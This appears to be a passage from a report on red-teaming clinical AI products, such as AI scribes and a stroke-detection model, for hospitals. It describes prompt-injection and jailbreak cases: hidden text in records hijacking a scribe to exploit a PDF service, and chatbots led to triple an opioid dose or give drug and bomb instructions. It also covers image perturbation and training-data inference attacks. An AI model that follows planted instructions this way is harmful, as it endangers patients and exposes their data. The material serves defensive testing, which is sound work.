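**Unsafe handling of outputs** means that another program uses the model's output without checking that it is safe. HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) describes a severe case in an unnamed AI scribe that documented visits for more than two million patients a week. In autumn 2025, a researcher at HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, saw a doctor using the scribe at an appointment. Within two hours, the company's team had found a chain of weaknesses. Hidden text in an imported record could take control of the model, whose output could then exploit a faulty service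 that turned notes into PDF files. That service had access to almost everything, including cloud credentials, connections to Epic and other EHRs, and two weeks of transcripts.

The supplier held SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates, neither of which requires testing for prompt injection. HiddenLayer doesn't report the number of attempts, any response from the supplier, or the supplier's agreement to the test. Outsiders can't check the account because the supplier is unnamed. Still, the attack chain is technically plausible, and a team that tested only the model or only the PDF service might have missed it. Improper output handling fell from fifth to last on the 2026 OWASP list, which is a good reason not to use the ranking as a test plan.

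Testers can check for this without hijacking the model. They send hostile output directly to the program that normally receives the model's output, simulating a model under an attacker's control. If the program runs a command, fetches a file or places an order as a result, they record a finding. To fix the flaw, the supplier should make the program accept only a fixed structure, such as a list of drug names and doses, and run the program in isolation with only the credentials it needs.

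### Attacks on the stroke model

The stroke model takes no written instructions, so its test is different. For altered images, the testers check whether someone can change a scan on its way to the model without the system rejecting it, and how small a change moves the score across the cutoff. For both checks, they send stored scans without names through the copy.

If the product scores a scan that was altered in transit, the testers report a finding, and encrypting and authenticating the connection fixes it. They also report a finding if a change too small for a radiologist to see makes the model score a blocked artery as clear. The supplier can partly fix this by training the model on altered images, which usually helps against the kinds of change used in training but less against others. Securing the connection comes first, because an attacker who can't alter scans can't exploit the model's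 sensitivity to small changes.

The other class of attack is meant to reveal information about the patients whose scans trained the model. Models tend to give higher confidence scores to examples they were trained on, so an unusually high score may reveal that a particular person's scan was in the training set. Only the supplier can confirm whose scans were used, so it has to take part in the test. It might give the testers 500 training scans and 500 similar scans that were not used in training, in random order. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, give or take three percentage points. If the testers get 60% right, the model is leaking information about its training data.

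Returning only an alert or a rounded score gives an attacker less information, and limiting the number of queries also helps. If the leak persists, the supplier may have to retrain the model with a method that restricts how much any one patient's data can influence it. Most hospitals can treat this risk as a low priority, because an attacker generally needs a patient's scan already to learn whether it was in the training set, and having the scan offers a more direct way to harm the patient's privacy. An attack that reconstructs part of a patient's data from the model's outputs would be far more serious, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council includes it in the scope of red teaming.

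### Unsafe text and actual harm

Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, carried out two published tests that led to arguments over whether it had found anything that mattered.

In January 2026 Mindgard tested the public chatbot of Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions in a Utah pilot without a doctor's direct sign-off. The researchers fed the chatbot false regulatory news and got it to triple a dose of OxyContin, recommend methamphetamine and say that the authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), Mindgard wrote to Doctronic's support team on 23 January and two days later got an automated message saying the issue was resolved. Mindgard wrote again on 27 January to say that the flaws were still there and that it would go public, and the ticket was closed again two days later.

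Doctronic replied that a chatbot's text doesn't authorise a prescription. It said the Utah version can only renew drugs a patient already takes, from a list of 190 that excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin. Doctronic's co-chief executive also said Mindgard had tested a single session of a structurally different system. Mindgard's founder answered that he couldn't prove or disprove that another version existed (MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026)). Utah's AI office sided with Doctronic but called this kind of stress-testing valuable.

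The other test was of Heidi, an AI scribe that 1,250 doctors and front-line staff use in New Zealand's emergency departments. Mindgard used only typed prompts to get Heidi to rewrite its standing instructions. Heidi then offered diagnoses, instructions for making drugs and bombs, and a guide for doctors on stealing a patient's identity. Heidi's head of security said that users had not been harmed and that the company had already identified the problem and a fix. Green's *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise* reports that Health New Zealand called it a minor issue confined to one test session.

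The suppliers have the stronger argument about direct harm, because in both tests only the attacker saw the output, and a doctor who wanted a bomb recipe could get one without an AI scribe. But the tests do show that the models' instructions offered little protection. If text planted in a referral letter could also override those instructions, the victim would be a patient who had typed nothing into the system. Neither test, as reported, tried this, and the press reports give no success rates.

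A tester can settle such disputes by proving the impact. Testers trace the planted text through the copy of the note tool to see whether the false statement reaches the draft and whether it stays there after a clinician's review. If the tool can queue orders, they also check whether a wrong order arrives in the copy's pharmacy queue. They stop at the first step that shows the harm and keep only the evidence they need. For example, opening one invented patient's chart is enough to prove that charts can be opened.

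Doctronic's objection about versions applies to any test copy. A hospital's copy may have tidier permissions than the live product, where staff have added exceptions for years. It may lack the configuration that contains the flaw, as with MyChart. It doesn't have tired clinicians, real referral letters in many formats or undocumented links to old equipment. Testing it also can't show whether the hospital's night staff would notice an attack.

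The hospital can compare the test copy's settings, model version and token permissions with the live product's, line by line, before and after the test. It can then run a few harmless checks on the live system, such as reading a token's lifetime or requesting an invented patient's chart from an account that shouldn't have access to it, while someone who can switch the product off watches.

### Report, repair and retest

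The test report should let the supplier reproduce each finding. For an attack on the model, it should give the exact versions and settings, the number of attempts and successes, and the results without the attack. It should also describe the team. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the make-up of a red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model can significantly affect the results. The wording of successful attacks should go in a separate annex for the few people who need it.

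If a finding is dangerous enough, the testers phone the hospital the same day so it can switch off the affected function before the report is written. For each of the other findings, the hospital and the supplier agree on an owner and a date. The Health Sector Coordinating Council says to track AI findings to closure as rigorously as those from an ordinary penetration test. Mindgard's experience with the support ticket suggests that the tester, or at least the hospital, should decide when a finding is closed, rather than the supplier's help desk.

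A retest has to go beyond the original attack. For prompt injection, the testers write letters that the supplier hasn't seen and run the same number of drafts as before. They also rerun the harmless letters, because a filter that deletes suspicious sentences may also delete real symptoms. Microsoft, for example, had rolled out fixes for its service to all regions by 2 July 2024, but Tenable could still reach an internal service by another route when it retested. Microsoft said that this route gave no access to other customers' data.

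### What clinicians find

Security specialists look for ways to bypass a product's safeguards, but clinicians are better at noticing answers that sound right and would harm the patient. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang and colleagues had 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals test ChatGPT with realistic clinical cases. Medically trained reviewers checked the 1,504 responses to 376 prompts and found 20.1% inappropriate.

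Hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, made up 51.3% of the bad responses, or about one in ten of all responses, according to *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*. Indirect questions in an assertive tone were especially likely to trigger them, and a hurried doctor could easily ask a question that way without intending an attack.

These models are old, and the participants were trying to make them fail, so 20% is not an everyday error rate. The comparison between versions is more useful because it shows that an update can lower the overall rate of inappropriate responses and still introduce new ones. The rate fell from 25.8% with GPT-3.5 to 16% with GPT-4, but it was 20.4% with the later GPT-4o. Of the responses that were appropriate with GPT-3.5, 21.5% were inappropriate with newer models.

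A clinician would probably not have found the faulty PDF service that HiddenLayer described, and a security tester might not notice that a draft gives ten times the right dose of digoxin. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) assigns technical teams to look for weaknesses in the model and domain specialists to judge the effect in the real world. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes a conference workshop where clinicians and computer scientists tested GPT-4o and two other models together. None of the testers was known to work for the models' developers.

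For the note tool, the security tester can work out which parts of a draft an attacker can change, and the clinician can say which changes a colleague would believe and act on. Without the clinician, the testers are likely to demonstrate something shocking, like the bomb recipe, even though a missing allergy would be much more dangerous.

### Rating severity by harm to the patient

Security teams usually rate flaws with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives a score from 0 to 10. Suppose the worst finding is the letter that removes a penicillin allergy from the draft. It scores 4.3, or Medium, in CVSS 3.1 if it is rated as an easy attack over the network that needs no login, relies on a clinician to open the letter and alters a little data. Using the highest value for altered data raises the score to 6.5, still Medium. A similarly easy flaw that let an outsider read every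 transcript without a clinician's help would score 7.5, or High.

CVSS rates damage to information and systems. Version 4.0 can also record danger to people, but the base score, which suppliers usually quote, does not include it.

Clinical researchers have their own ways of rating errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians tried an AI scribe and rated the errors in 356 of its notes from 0 to 5 by the harm each could cause if left uncorrected. In their laboratory study of medical advice, Lee and colleagues instead graded whole scenarios, rating unsafe drugs in pregnancy as critical and herbal remedies in place of diabetes treatment as medium (Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026)).

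A hospital could combine this approach with the four impact classes of the Health Sector Coordinating Council. A clinician first picks the class that fits the worst credible harm. The team then lowers it by one class for each safeguard that stopped at least nine in ten of the errors during the test. For the missing allergy, with invented results, the rating might go like this:

1. **Harm.** The patient mentioned the allergy for the first time at this visit, so the EHR's allergy list doesn't contain it. Another doctor relies on the note and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a reaction that could be fatal. The finding starts as Critical.
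2. **Clinician's review.** Six clinicians each watched ten acted visits and checked the affected drafts. They noticed the omission in 41 of 60 drafts, or 68%. This is below nine in ten, so the class stays the same.
3. **Allergy warning.** The EHR warns only about allergies on its list, so it wouldn't help this patient. The final rating is Critical.
4. **After the repair.** The supplier adds a program that compares the draft with the transcript. In the retest, it catches 37 of 39 omissions, or 95%, and the rating falls to High.

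The team should also record the likelihood. The attack worked in 19% of drafts and clinicians missed 32% of the omissions, so about 6% of planted letters would lead to a signed note without the allergy. An attacker can send more than one letter. With ten letters about ten patients, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 46%.

For harm to count as credible, a clinician should be able to describe each step from the error to the injury, and each step should be something that happens in ordinary practice. Without this requirement, every finding would be rated Critical, because almost any error in a hospital could conceivably kill someone, and the supplier would stop paying attention. A misspelt street name won't meet the requirement, but some data leaks will, such as a transcript that mentions a violent partner.

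If clinicians miss a third of the dangerous errors in a test, even though they know somebody is watching, the hospital can't rely on their review to keep the note tool in the Medium class and should move it up to High.

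## How often should products be tested, and who can do it?

A penetration test covers one version of a product, as it was on the days of the test. If the note tool passed in March, gained permission to queue orders in April and switched to a new language model from Company B in May, the latest report on file would still be the one from March, which covers neither change.

The usual benchmark is one test a year, which appears in both the HIPAA proposal and the HSCC guide's sample contract. If weaknesses are equally likely to appear at any time of year, each one exists for six months on average before the next test. Testing twice a year cuts that average to three months but doubles the cost. Testing after changes can cut it to days, because deliberate changes introduce many of the weaknesses.

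### Calendar or events?

| Event | Example for the note tool | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Company B replaces the language model | Reference cases, and reworded versions of earlier injection attacks |
| New data connection | The tool starts reading scanned faxes | Injection through the faxes, and whose records the connection exposes |
| Wider permissions | The tool can now queue orders | Every action the new token allows, and whether planted text can trigger it |
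| New attack class | Researchers find a new way to hide instructions in audio | That attack, on the current version |

These tests can be short, since a new model version doesn't require retesting the login page. The team should also reread its old findings after each change, because their ratings may be out of date. For example, if a product that could only write drafts is later allowed to place orders, planted text that could only have spoiled a draft might now trigger an order, even though the model is the same.

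A hospital needs full tests on fixed dates as well as tests after specific events, because some events go unnoticed. Company B may replace the model behind an alias without telling anyone. Permissions tend to grow through small exceptions, none of which looks big enough to justify a test. Attackers also get better while the product stays the same. Full tests on fixed dates catch some of the resulting problems.

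The simplest way to trigger event testing is to add a question to the change control form about whether the change affects the model, its data sources or its permissions. If it does, the change waits for a test. For a hosted product, the hospital has to rely on the supplier's notice or an alarm from the reference cases to know when to test.

### Is once a year enough when AI finds the flaws?

In November 2026, hospitals had to respond to a flaw that a yearly test would almost certainly have missed. It was in Java, a programming language that many servers depend on, and could let an attacker take over a server without a password. According to Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*, a researcher at the security company Calif used AI to find the flaw in an hour and had a working exploit two hours later. The AI cost less than $200.

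Details leaked before the planned disclosure, so Calif published its findings on 17 November, and CISA urged everyone to patch. By the next day, hospital teams were searching their networks, medical devices and internet-facing programs for affected copies of Java, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026). John Riggi of the American Hospital Association described a race to "patch before they hack", though the association knew of no effect on hospital operations beyond the work of responding. Attackers were trying to exploit the flaw by 19 November, but Kovacs (2026), in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*, reported no confirmed successes.

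Finding every copy of Java was difficult because suppliers often bundle it in their products, and a hospital's inventory may not list it separately. Each company that distributes Java also released its fix on its own schedule, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps*. Hospitals without an SBOM for a product had to wait for its supplier to tell them whether it contained Java.

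Hospitals were somewhat lucky that the flaw affects only certain processors and that an attack has to suit the Java version and the application. The next flaw may be easier to exploit, and there will probably be many more. OpenAI, whose model helped find serious flaws in the PHP language in October, expects similar findings to "increase sharply in the coming months" (Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026)).

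For flaws in widely shared software, an accurate list of components, fast patching and a well-divided network help much more than extra penetration tests, even monthly ones. A test in October would have found the Java flaw only if the testers had happened to discover it themselves, and a test in December would have shown only that somebody had forgotten to patch.

Waiting for official confirmation of attacks is also too slow. Oracle patched a flaw in its WebLogic server software in January 2026, and decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit it from 22 January. SecurityWeek reported that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 24 August, seven months later.

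The case for testing more often is stronger for weaknesses in the product itself, such as a token with too many permissions. The hospital won't find these in a public database. If AI makes it easier to look for them, attackers may try products that weren't worth their time before. A yearly test by people is still reasonable, but only if the hospital also has automated tests run in between and extra tests done after the events in the table.

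### Patching every night

Some hospital executives already expect to patch and test software faster. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos* collected their reactions to Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic first gave only selected companies access so they could fix their products. Jefferson Health in Philadelphia was arranging same-day patching windows with its clinical departments. Robert Eardley of University Hospitals in Cleveland said his staff might need fully automated testing to keep up with "nightly code change cycles".

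Scott Dresen of Corewell Health was less alarmed. He said such models don't create entirely new risks but shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. That seems right for most hospital software. However, these are executives' plans and opinions, and the article doesn't show how many systems can patch in a day. Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida said that hospitals run on thin or negative margins and can't easily take clinical systems offline for upgrades.

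Nightly patches also conflict with careful approval of changes. "Patching that much, that quickly, makes systems less stable," Karolis Kaciulis of the security company Surfshark told Reuters, as quoted by Inquisitr.

Stored reference cases resolve much of this conflict. Suppose the stroke model's server uses Java to receive images, and the supplier sends an urgent fix. The fix shouldn't change the model, so the stored scans should get the same scores and trigger the same alerts as before. If they do, and a test alert arrives, staff can put the fix into service within the hour. If a score changes, they can isolate the server and ask the supplier why. The people who normally approve changes can review the paperwork afterwards.

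In August the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians, set up a cybersecurity group to address the risks from models like Mythos. The group has nearly 100 members and planned to meet every two weeks (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*). CHAI (2026) promised a defensive playbook, an offensive playbook and a risk assessment tool by the end of the year. As of early December, it doesn't appear to have released the playbooks.

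The group's leaders include the security chiefs of Johns Hopkins and Hartford HealthCare, but also the security chief of Abridge, which sells a note-drafting tool, and Ed Gaudet of Censinet, who co-led the HSCC guide. Suppliers know things about their products that hospitals don't, so it makes sense to include them. When the playbooks come out, it will be worth checking how they divide testing between suppliers and hospitals.

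### What does a clean result prove?

Suppose testers plant instructions in 300 referral letters and the note tool never follows them. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate. That limit is about 10% after 30 attempts and 0.1% after 3,000. Even a 1% success rate would give an attacker who sent 100 letters a 63% chance of at least one success.

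The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is often untrue. If the testers wrote only 20 letters and had the tool draft a note from each one 15 times, they would also have 300 clean drafts. But if a given letter either always works or never does, they have made only 20 independent attempts, and the limit is about 14%. They would have learned more in the same time by testing more letters with fewer drafts of each.

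The limit also covers only attempts like the ones the testers made. If, for example, one wording in 10,000 gets past the tool's filter, testers who try 300 wordings at random have a 97% chance of missing it. An attacker would instead change the wording after each failure, keep whatever seemed to help and try again, perhaps with an AI model doing the writing. Once the attacker finds a wording that works, later letters that use it may succeed almost every time.

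For this reason, when a test finds no successful attack, the effort behind it is more informative than the number of attempts. "No success in 300 letters" is weaker evidence than "two experienced testers spent eight days adapting their attacks and never changed a draft". The second result shouldn't be given as a percentage, because nobody knows how the next attacker compares with those two testers.

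A hospital can also check how well the testers find weaknesses by planting some in the copy. For example, it could give one account improper access to an invented patient's record and switch off one filter. If the testers miss both, a clean result on everything else is very weak evidence that the product is secure. Finding both is mildly reassuring, though a real weakness may be subtler than a planted one. Someone has to keep a list of the planted weaknesses and make sure they don't end up in the live product.

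### Who should test?

| Tester | Access | Independence | Cost to one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Its own code, prompts and logs, and its own models' weights | Low | None directly |
| Hospital | Its own settings, accounts and workflow, but only the outside of a hosted model | High when judging the supplier, low when judging its own mistakes | Staff time |
| Independent firm | Whatever the contracts allow | Depends on who pays and who controls the report | High |
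| Shared laboratory | Copies that suppliers agree to provide | Potentially high | Low if many hospitals share it |

Suppliers can test their products most deeply and most often, and can fix what they find the same day. But they have a conflict of interest, because they lose sales if they find something embarrassing. Hospitals don't have that conflict, but few employ anyone who knows how to attack a language model.

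An independent firm has the skills, but its independence needs checking. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, launched a public tracker on 1 December that compares how well leading AI models resist attacks, including instructions hidden in outside content. According to its press release, it pays for these public evaluations itself, controls their content and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also does private evaluations for AI companies, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, which publishes its own models. These ties don't mean the results are wrong, and the firm releases them openly, so outsiders can examine them. A firm that tests the note tool should disclose at least as much.

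A hospital could look up the model behind its note tool on such a tracker if the supplier discloses which model it is. A poor result would justify asking questions, but a good result wouldn't show that the product is secure, because the tracker tests the model without the supplier's prompts, filters and access tokens.

Shared laboratories are the least developed option. Georgia Tech is working with three hospital organisations in Georgia to build an imitation hospital network where IT staff can test defences and patches without risking patient care. ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, is providing up to $12 million, and the project is in the first of about three years, according to TechTarget's *Georgia Tech builds network sandbox to test hospital cyber defenses*. If 500 hospitals used the network, this funding would come to at most $24,000 per hospital.

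The project is about hospital networks in general, not AI products, but a laboratory like this could presumably also run copies of the stroke model or the note tool if suppliers provided them. The lead researcher, Brendan Saltaformaggio, says the variety of devices and connections in a real hospital is very hard to recreate in a lab, so a product that passes there could still be badly set up at a particular hospital.

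It still looks best for the supplier to pay for an outside test that all its customers share, and for each hospital to check only its own setup. A shared laboratory would be most useful for comparing competing products under the same attacks, since suppliers have little reason to arrange such comparisons.

### Can AI agents do the testing?

Skilled testers are scarce and expensive, so it would help if AI agents could do some of the work. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tested in June whether they can, on small models that make predictions from tables of patient data. Each agent received a model, a dataset and an audit specification that outlined every attack in pseudocode (a program sketched in plain language). The agent had to write the working code, run the attacks, combine the results into a score from 0 to 100 and save a report.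 It could run at most 40 commands and got no human help.

| Part of the score | Weight | What the agent measured |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to altered inputs | 35% | How much worse the model ranks patients after small changes chosen to mislead it |
| Training data privacy | 25% | How well an attacker can tell whose records trained the model |
| Calibration | 20% | Whether predicted probabilities match what happened to patients |
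| Distance to a changed answer | 20% | How many small steps towards a patient of the opposite class it takes to flip the prediction |

The task had six variants. Three used a breast cancer dataset with 569 samples, and three used about 70,000 intensive care records to predict deaths in hospital. For each dataset, one model had no defence, one had corrected probabilities and one had trained on attacked examples. Three AI models each tried every variant three times, for a total of 54 runs.

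| AI model | Fully correct runs | Average commands per run | API cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | 4.7 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | 10.4 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | 16.9 | $27 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got through all six variants in about 25 minutes. GPT-4o stopped without a report in five runs and saved an empty file in another. In the seventh failed run, it got all four parts right but combined them incorrectly, reporting 34.84 instead of the reference score of 56.84. A wrong total is the most worrying failure in practice because it looks like a finished audit, while a missing report is obvious. With only 18 runs, GPT-4o's true success rate could be from 39% to 80%, but it is a 2024 model, so this hardly matters for agents that a hospital would use now.

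The experiment shows that agents can carry out a predefined audit cheaply and repeatably, but not that they can find unknown flaws in a hospital product. The specification listed the attacks to run, and a run counted as fully correct if its total was within 5 points of an answer Eniolade already had and each part was within 0.10. The audited models had no login, no API and no connection to an EHR. The stroke model reads images, so it would need a different version of the audit, and the method doesn't fit the note tool at all.

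The overall score can mislead because it is an average, and an attacker needs only one weakness. Small changes to the inputs almost completely reversed the undefended breast cancer model's ranking of patients, so it got 0.004 out of 1 for that part. It still scored 57 out of 100 overall because its scores on the other parts raised the average.

The models trained on attacked examples scored a perfect 1.0 for the same part. Eniolade explains that the training may have worked, or the attack may have been too weak. The attack used a simpler stand-in model to choose its changes, which may have been little better than noise for the real model. This is the same problem as with the 300 referral letters.

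Newer models have gone well beyond set audits in ordinary software, as with Calif's Java flaw and the hole in MyChart's audit trail that Epic found with Claude Mythos. The EU's cybersecurity agency and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, used frontier models to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the potential issues the models reported and confirmed 95% of them as genuine, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. That figure doesn't measure how many flaws the models missed.

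No one seems to have shown an agent tracing an attack on a clinical AI product all the way from a planted letter to a wrong order yet. Given what agents can do with ordinary code, they can probably do a good part of this already. For now, a sensible use is to have agents rerun known attacks in new wordings after every update, while people choose the targets and clinicians judge the harm. Eniolade's agents worked in a sealed environment with no internet access, and a hospital should insist on the same.

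### How many hospitals test their AI?

No academic or hospital-association survey appears to report how many hospitals have had anyone test their AI products by attacking them. Eniolade writes that hospitals deploy clinical models without formal adversarial testing, but doesn't say how many do.

Most US hospitals use AI, but few healthcare organisations have a fully staffed IT security team, so regular testing is probably uncommon.

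The American Hospital Association already surveys hospitals about AI and could add questions on whether anyone has tested the product by trying to attack it in the past year, whether the test included the model, and whether the hospital has seen the results. Asking only whether a hospital "evaluates" its AI wouldn't show whether anyone has tested its security, because checking a model's accuracy also counts as evaluation.

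### A programme for a small hospital and a large one

| When | Small hospital | Large system |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Read the supplier's test summary for date, version and scope, then do four local checks | Test a copy with security staff, clinicians and, for the riskiest products, an outside firm |
| Every night | Run an automatic vulnerability scan, and have the supplier run reference cases | Run its own scans and reference cases |
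| After a change | Compare settings and permissions, and rerun a few reference cases | Also run automated attacks, and have people test any new connection or permission |
| Every year | Get a new test summary, repeat the local checks and practise switching the product off | Commission an outside test of the riskiest products, with planted weaknesses |
| After a flaw in shared software | Search SBOMs, contact suppliers and isolate anything without a patch | Patch the same day where possible, rerun reference cases and look for signs of an earlier break-in |

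The four local checks need no special skill. The tester tries to log in with a former employee's account, tries to open a fictitious patient's record from a clinician's account that shouldn't have access to it, tries to continue a session after logging out, and then checks that the log recorded all three attempts. This might take an afternoon per product. These checks won't reveal whether a product is vulnerable to prompt injection, but they cover some of the mistakes that an ordinary intruder would exploit first.

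If the supplier has no test report that covers the model, a small hospital can't test the model itself, but it can limit the harm from a successful attack. For the note tool, it can make some of the emergency restrictions permanent, such as blocking outside letters and write access to the EHR. This makes the tool less convenient, but removing a permission costs almost nothing and works even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

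A large hospital system may run dozens of AI products and can't fully test each one every year. It could rank them by whether they read text from outsiders, whether they can change records or place orders, and how many patients' data they can open. The note tool would rank near the top despite its Medium impact class. The stroke model would rank low on all three criteria but belongs near the top too, because a missed stroke can kill. Products that change little and have little access could wait two or three years, unless one of the events in the first table happens sooner.

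Large hospital systems could also save small hospitals a lot of work by sharing test results, where their contracts allow it. Each shared result should state the product version, settings and permissions at the time of the test. If the large system had switched off order queuing and the small hospital uses it, the test missed the most dangerous feature.
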